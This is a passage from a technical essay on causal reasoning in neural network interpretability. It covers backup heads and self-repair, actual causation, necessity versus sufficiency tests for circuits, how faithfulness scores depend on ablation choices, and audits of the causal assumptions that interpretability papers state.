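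The rest of the network might respond the same way to any sufficiently large disturbance. To test this, *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did as much damage when removed as the three name-copying heads. It then ranked the other heads by how much their importance grew after each removal. The ranking identified the documented backups with a score of 0.94 for the name-copying heads and 0.40 for the matched sets, where 0.5 is chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image model with random disturbances of the same size, and similarly found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed. Part of the compensation may still be a response to what the ablation inserted, which is the problem of spoofing.

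### Redundant causes

Self-repair is an instance of preemption, an old problem in the philosophy of causation. The usual test of whether one event caused another, called the but-for test in law, is whether the second would have happened without the first. In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so the test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause.

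A head with a perfect backup is in Suzy's position. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a high direct effect and complete self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. It is certainly not idle, because the answer came through it in the ordinary run. Its total effect of zero shows only that the answer would have come from elsewhere if the head had failed. An idle component would also have a total effect of zero, so we can't distinguish the two by total effect alone.

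### Actual causation

McGrath and colleagues raise the related question of whether the ablated layer or the layers that compensate for it are responsible for the output. They suggest the theory of actual causation, which deals with the causes of a particular event instead of general effects. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, counts X = x as an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold:

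1. X = x and the event both occurred.
2. There is a set of other variables such that, if they are frozen at the values they actually had, changing X to some other value prevents the event.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions, if X consists of several variables.

The second condition solves the puzzle if the model includes variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock didn't hit it, because the bottle was already broken. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. No fact we could hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle if he doesn't throw. *Causes and Explanations*, an earlier paper by Halpern and Judea Pearl, states that the model must contain a variable whose value depends on which of the two was the actual cause.

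In the toy model of self-repair, freezing f at 0 and changing x from 2 to 0 changes y from 2 to 0, so x = 2 is an actual cause of y = 2. A direct effect is the special case in which the researcher freezes every other variable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze only the backup heads. Removing the three heads then still left an average margin of about 1.7 in favour of the right name, so the average is not evidence that those heads are an actual cause of the model's preferring that name. They may be a cause on individual prompts, and freezing more components could change the conclusion.

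*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects to freezing Billy's rock as a miss. In the standard model Billy never misses, so a world where Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still fails to hit contradicts that assumption. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) concedes that freezing looks ad hoc at first, but defends it as a way to isolate causation along one path by fixing everything off that path. Path patching has the same purpose. The objection is much weaker for neural networks, because a researcher can hold a backup head at its ordinary output and run the rest of the network. The resulting combination of activations may still be one that no prompt produces.

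A more serious difficulty is that the definition allows X to change to any value in its range. In the toy model, changing f from 0 to 5 also changes y, so f = 0 is another actual cause of y = 2, although f contributed nothing. In a real network, almost any component could change the model's answer if a researcher set it to an extreme enough value. To get a useful result, the researcher must restrict the allowed values, for example to zero or to values from matched prompts, and so must again decide what counts as a component's absence. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses Halpern's modified definition for network predictions, partly because it is easier to compute than the earlier versions.

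### Two sufficient causes at once

Overdetermination is a second kind of redundancy, in which both causes act fully. If the two rocks hit the bottle together and either would have broken it, freezing doesn't help, because Billy's rock did hit. On Halpern's definition, the two throws together are the cause, and each throw is part of a cause.

The earlier example by Khemais, in which the sign of a score determines the answer, has this form. Removing either of the two heads lowers the score from 5 to 1 and leaves the answer the same, while removing both lowers it to −3 and flips the answer. No component responds to either removal, so redundancy can keep the answer the same without any repair. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) uses a measure of responsibility for neural networks. A component's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the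 answer depends on that component. Here k is 1, so each head has a responsibility of 1/2.

Mueller argues that ablating one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. On this account, backup heads are a case of preemption, and a search would find the primary head but miss the backup until someone removed the primary. If the backup were perfect, the search would miss the primary head too. Ablations detect GPT-2's name-copying heads only because the backups restore just part of the lost performance.

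Mueller recommends ablating combinations of components, and also inserting a component's active value on prompts where it is usually inactive. The second test can find a cause that is sufficient but not necessary, such as either head in Khemais's example. *Skill Path* (2024) addresses preemption by intervening on all paths at once. This avoids the masking, but a change in the output then shows only that something in the group matters, not which part.

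One reply to Mueller is that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Mueller answers that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the search would more often miss components that carry those kinds. Another reply is that effects in networks come in degrees, so partial causes can still be detected. Removing one of Khemais's heads, for instance, lowers the score. Mueller responds that researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which turns the measurements back into yes-or-no judgments.

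The second reply is still strong for simultaneous causes. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that the contributions of components with the same effect usually add up, so each has a measurable share. But measuring the logit instead of the answer doesn't solve the problem for backup heads, because they restore part of the logit itself.

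## Which claims about a component each operation supports

Suppose a researcher zeroes an attention head and GPT-2 no longer completes a sentence with "Mary". The edit is a hard intervention on the head, and the output changed because of it. She could still describe the result in five ways:

1. The output depends on the head, on these prompts and compared with a head that writes zero.
2. The head is necessary, meaning that the model doesn't give the answer without it.
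3. The head is sufficient, meaning that the model gives the answer when only this head keeps its ordinary output, or when someone copies that output into a run on another prompt.
4. The head writes the answer directly, without help from later components.
5. The head computes a particular feature, such as which name occurs only once.

Her experiment supports the first claim, supports the second for the prompts on which the answer disappeared, and leaves the other three open. In the small network, the total effect of do(A = 0) doesn't separate A's direct effect from B's response. It also doesn't show that A computes 3x, because the edit deletes A's equation, and the ablated run would be the same if A had computed the square of x.

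Other operations support other claims:

| Operation | Arrows it changes | Value it supplies | Effect it measures | Claims it supports | Claims it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing for all readers | removes the arrows into the component | 0 | total effect | the output depends on the component; the component is necessary where the behaviour disappears | sufficiency; direct writing; idleness, if the effect is small |
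| Removal for one reader | replaces the value on one arrow out of the component | 0 or a donor's value | effect through that reader | the component contributes through that reader; it writes the answer directly, if the reader is the final conversion | necessity, since later components may make up the loss |
| Info intervention | cuts every arrow out of the component and keeps the arrows in | one chosen value for all children | total effect, which the researcher can break down by the component's actual value | the same as zeroing, and how the dependence varies with the component's ordinary output | the same as zeroing |
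| Projecting out a direction | removes the arrows into one coordinate; the neurons keep theirs | 0 along the direction | total effect of that coordinate at that point | the output depends on the coordinate there | that the coordinate is the concept; that the network encodes the concept nowhere else |
| Steering | none | the ordinary value plus a fixed vector | change in the output at each strength | adding the vector is sufficient to change the behaviour | necessity; that the network ordinarily uses the direction |
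| Attention knockout | removes the arrow from one position to another in chosen layers | an attention weight of 0, with the other weights rescaled | loss of the direct route, mixed with the effect of rescaling | the answer depends on attention between those positions in those layers | that no other route exists; which feature travels along the route |

None of these operations can establish the fifth claim alone. Removal compares a component's presence with its absence, but a feature has several values, and someone who claims that a component computes the feature should be able to predict the output for each value. *MIB* tests such predictions for two-digit addition, under the hypothesis that the network stores whether the units digits produce a carry. For example, a researcher runs 17 + 25, which has a carry, and inserts the supposed carry signal from 30 + 47, which has none. If the hypothesis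 is right, the network should answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed alignment search learns from data which directions hold the signal. At the layer where this method worked best, the network gave the predicted answer in 65% of tests on Llama-3.1 8B and 35% on Gemma-2 2B, so the carry variable is at most a partial description of how either model adds.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Necessity and sufficiency are independent. In Khemais's example, two heads each add 4 to a score of −3, so either head is sufficient for a positive total and neither is necessary. If the score started at −7, one head alone would bring it only to −3, so each head would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

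The same distinction applies to a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out four tests, which use an original prompt and a donor prompt with a different answer:

| Prompt the network runs on | Edit | Result if the circuit is right | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | give the circuit its donor values | the model loses the answer | necessity |
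| Original | give everything else its donor values | the model keeps the answer | sufficiency |
| Donor | give the circuit its original values | the model recovers the answer | sufficiency |
| Donor | give everything else its original values | the model still lacks the answer | necessity |

Keeping the original prompt and ablating every arrow outside the circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit on the donor prompt. With restoration, information about the original prompt can leave the circuit along arrows that the circuit doesn't include, which the ablation prevents.

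Papers sometimes test only necessity or only sufficiency but claim both. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) aims to test whether a set of neurons is both necessary and sufficient for arithmetic. From layer 16 onwards, it replaces the activations of MLP neurons outside the set with their averages, and it leaves every attention head intact. This can show that the chosen neurons are sufficient, given the intact heads and earlier layers. Showing that they are necessary would require ablating the chosen neurons themselves.

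Newer work often reports the two separately, though under several names. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses "completeness" to mean that ablating the circuit does about as much damage as ablating the whole model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) measures the same thing, because later components may compensate for a missing circuit, and calls the score "kill". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures how often the model still answers correctly using only the rest of the network. It also compares each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of arrows, and all 75 circuits scored better than all of their random sets.

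The two scores can differ for the same set of heads. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts Llama models to languages with little training data, found a set of heads in Llama-3B that preserved accuracy well on several languages when the other heads were zeroed. Zeroing that set did much less damage than zeroing the paper's main circuit. The paper suggests that heads outside the set may do the same job, or that zeroing them may have removed interference, which would raise the score without the kept heads doing anything special.

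### What a circuit's score measures

Researchers usually report sufficiency as faithfulness, the percentage of the full model's logit difference that survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their name circuit in GPT-2. They had replaced whole heads with averages at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the test:

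- Ablating individual arrows instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%.
- Resampling gave lower scores than averages.
- Ablating at every position, instead of only those outside the circuit, lowered the score.
- Computing the averages from more prompts raised it.

The small network shows how the choice between ablating components and ablating arrows can matter. Suppose a proposed circuit contains A, B and every arrow except the one from A to B. A test that ablates components leaves the network unchanged, because no component is outside the circuit, so Y stays at 4 and the score is 100%. A test that ablates arrows sends 0 from A to B, which gives Y = 7 and a score of 175%. Only the second test checks whether the arrow from A to B can be left out, and Miller and colleagues accordingly recommend testing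 a circuit made of arrows by ablating arrows.

The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether the averaging over prompts comes before or after the division. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower score on their task too. Scores on single prompts varied enormously, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that matches the model on average can therefore fail to match it on many of the prompts it is supposed to explain.

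Some of these choices are mistakes that a careful researcher can avoid, but the choice of replacement value can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so that researchers know the true algorithm. One program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The arrow from the input to its second-layer head carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. Resampling leaves that information intact while zeroing destroys it, so the arrow belongs in the circuit only under zeroing. An earlier evaluation found that three search methods based on resampling fell short, but it had scored them against the circuit that zeroing requires. All three were perfect when scored against the resampling circuit.

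Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation "partly determines the task". Zeroing the rest of GPT-2 tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all, whereas replacing the rest with averages over similar sentences tests for the part that picks the right name. This doesn't make sufficiency arbitrary, but anyone claiming it has to specify what the test left in place outside the circuit.

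*MIB* tried to standardise such tests by fixing the donor prompt for every original. It also splits faithfulness into two measures, because researchers had used the word both for finding components that help on a task and for finding all components that affect it, helpful or not. The second measure is how far a search method's circuits, at ten sizes, are from matching the model exactly, so 0 is best. On the name task in GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75. Circuits found by edge attribution patching scored 0.03 when the search used donor values, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with fitted constants. This doesn't show that donor values are better in general, because *MIB* also tests circuits with donor values, and it notes that using the same values in search and test would favour them.

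The exact effect of each arrow wasn't always the best guide either. It did very well on GPT-2, scoring 0.02, but on Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49 and the approximate method did better, with 0.15. This may be partly because the exact search used fewer examples, but the effect of ablating one arrow also need not predict the effect of ablating thousands together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

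A circuit can also score well because of which components are ablated. If two components outside the circuit cancel each other out, ablating both hides their effects, and the circuit looks sufficient although the network uses both. Ablating random subsets of the outside components, or the subset that does the most damage, would expose the pair. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, early on, patching in values from other prompts easily gave good scores but produced unsatisfying circuits, so the paper used averages instead. It also reports that its circuits still aren't fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that treats paths through the network separately.

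Scores also depend on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's arrows on variants of the name task. On its scale, where 1 is a full match, a circuit found on two-person sentences scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with filler scored 0.33 on the two-person sentences, better than the two-person circuit. Since the two-person circuit scored close to 0 even on its own kind of sentence, these circuits were too poor to reveal much about GPT-2, but they show that success on one kind of prompt is weak evidence about another.

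### Estimands and equivalence classes

All these scores report what happened under some set of interventions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often draw conclusions of a stronger kind. They use Pearl's causal hierarchy, which sorts questions into three levels:

- Association: do certain activations go along with the model refusing a request?
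- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence from one level doesn't by itself answer questions at the next. Ablation and patching give interventional evidence, so a researcher may report that the edit changes refusals on the prompts she tested. Calling the component "the refusal mechanism" is a stronger claim, because it implies that no other mechanism would account for the refusals and that the result holds on new prompts.

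An estimand is the quantity whose exact value would answer the question. For an ablation study, it is usually the average change in some score over a set of prompts. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. On the inputs x = 0, 1, 2 and 5, for example, every intervention on A, B and Y gives the same results whether A computes 3x or three times the absolute value of x. The evidence identifies the class that contains both hypotheses, but distinguishing between them requires a negative input.

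Joshi and colleagues describe several common mismatches between evidence and claims. For example, a paper might report that patching some heads changes the answer and call those heads "the" mechanism, although other heads might have had the same effect. Or it might report that a steering vector makes a model refuse more often and conclude that the model represents refusal, although the vector may mix several concepts.

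Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which they assigned to levels of the hierarchy. They accept that such verbs may be just convention in the field, and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

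### Audits of stated assumptions

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), another position paper, looks for the assumptions behind such claims. It lists three for activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, patching doesn't activate parallel pathways that were dormant, and the score captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu object that papers report a good score as if it established these assumptions. For instance, a large patching effect may have travelled along a pathway that was dormant until patching activated it.

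In a first audit of 10 papers, none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed some of them and four didn't state any. Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so with caveats. Only two, both about how interpretability methods fail, separated the score from the assumptions. One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts aren't estimates for the field.

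A second audit covered 30 papers with two coders, and again neither found a dedicated section. Under a strict rule for settling disagreements, 19 papers substituted a score for assumptions, and under a permissive rule, 26 did. The coders' agreement on this question was moderate, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions was lower, at 0.26. Lin and Liu warn that the exact counts are sensitive to the coding rules and consider the absence of dedicated sections the robust result. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text contained such a section. The smaller audit is better evidence on that point because it searched the main texts.

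They propose that every causal paper name its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. They use Wang and colleagues' circuit as an example, and would have liked a test of whether patching activates parallel pathways. This is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, who discovered and reported the backup heads. But a reader who saw only the 87% figure would not know that other heads could take over.

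### What exact reruns can settle

A good reply to both position papers is that many of the assumptions needed in medicine are unnecessary for networks, because a researcher can rerun a network exactly on the same prompt.

The reply succeeds against part of the argument. Joshi and colleagues treat the claim that a component is necessary on a particular prompt as counterfactual, which means it requires a model of what stays fixed. For the network's own components, the researcher has that model. She can run the prompt with and without the head's output set to zero and compare the answers. Joshi and colleagues grant something close to this, since their refusal example allows the conclusion that the edit would have caused a refusal on a given run.

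The researcher has to decide what stays fixed when she asks what Y would have been if A had been 0. If she keeps x = 2 and overwrites A, Y is 1. If she instead changes the input until A is 0, then x is 0 and so is Y. *The Tangled Web They Weave* favors changing the input and running the unchanged network, because this respects the constraints under which the network operates. Both answers are exact, but only overwriting A isolates its contribution.

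Exact runs also don't remove the need for sampling, because a claim about an average covers more prompts and interventions than anyone runs. By Asiaee's formula, it takes 738 runs to estimate a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. That holds only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance, but in practice people decide when to stop after looking at the results. Asiaee's method allows for this, but the researcher must still state which prompts and interventions the average covers. For example, a high score shows that an explanation survives mild edits if each test swaps a tenth of the variables between two prompts, and much larger edits if each test swaps half.

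The reply does not meet the demand for a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and the neurons of a single circuit could be interpreted in several consistent ways. The researchers also wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. Each algorithm matched perfectly in more than one place.

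More experiments of the same kind would not have helped, because the researchers had already run them all. So even when nothing about the network is hidden, there can still be several explanations that the experiments can't distinguish. Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters, since an explanation that predicts and controls the network might be good enough. It probably is for someone who wants to know whether zeroing a head will change an answer. But someone who reports that a network computes XOR by first checking whether either input is 1 needs a reason to prefer that algorithm to the other.

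### Parts that create information and parts that pass it on

The claim that a component computes a feature also implies that the feature wasn't already in the component's input. Suppose the small network has an extra component C that copies A, and that B and Y receive A only through C. Then do(A = 0) and do(C = 0) both give Y = 1. The two components are equally necessary, although only A does the multiplication.

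*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) uses three trains to distinguish a component's total influence from what it adds itself. Train B waits for train A, and train C waits for B, so delays accumulate. One can ask how much less C's delay would vary if B always arrived on time, or if B added no delay to what it inherited from A. In an invented example, A, B and C add independent delays with variances of 9, 1 and 1, so C's total delay has a variance of 11. Making B punctual would reduce that variance by 10, while removing only the delay B adds would reduce it by 1.

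A variable's intrinsic causal contribution is computed from a model in which each variable is a function of its parents and its own noise term, which stands for whatever the variable adds. The contribution is how much less uncertain the outcome becomes once the variable's noise term is known. When noise terms interact, this reduction depends on which others are already known, so the calculation averages over all the orders in which they could become known. If A affects B, the corresponding intervention draws a new noise value for B but keeps B's dependence on A, which do(B = 0) would remove. An exact copy adds no noise, so its intrinsic contribution is zero.

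It is legitimate to ask both how much changing a component could affect a model's output and how much the component normally influences it. The driver of a bank's money transporter could have a large effect on revenue by stealing the money, but nobody would list the driver among the main influences on revenue unless thefts were common. Similarly, ablating an attention head that only relays a name does damage the output, but it doesn't show that the head produced the name.

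Path patching edits arrows, but it has the same limitation as zeroing because it doesn't account for how a variable got its information. The arrow-cutting measure that Janzing proposed with other colleagues in 2013 leaves this out by design, and Janzing and colleagues point out that the usual analysis of direct and indirect effects leaves it out too.

Their measure doesn't identify A in the small network either. A = 3x has no noise term, so its contribution is zero, just like C's, and the measure attributes everything to the prompt. Every component in an ordinary transformer also gets zero, because it transforms information from the prompt without adding any. A and C differ in how their outputs relate to their inputs. A receives 2 and sends 6, while C receives 6 and sends 6. An ablation overwrites the output, so the researcher has to compare input and output in the ordinary run.
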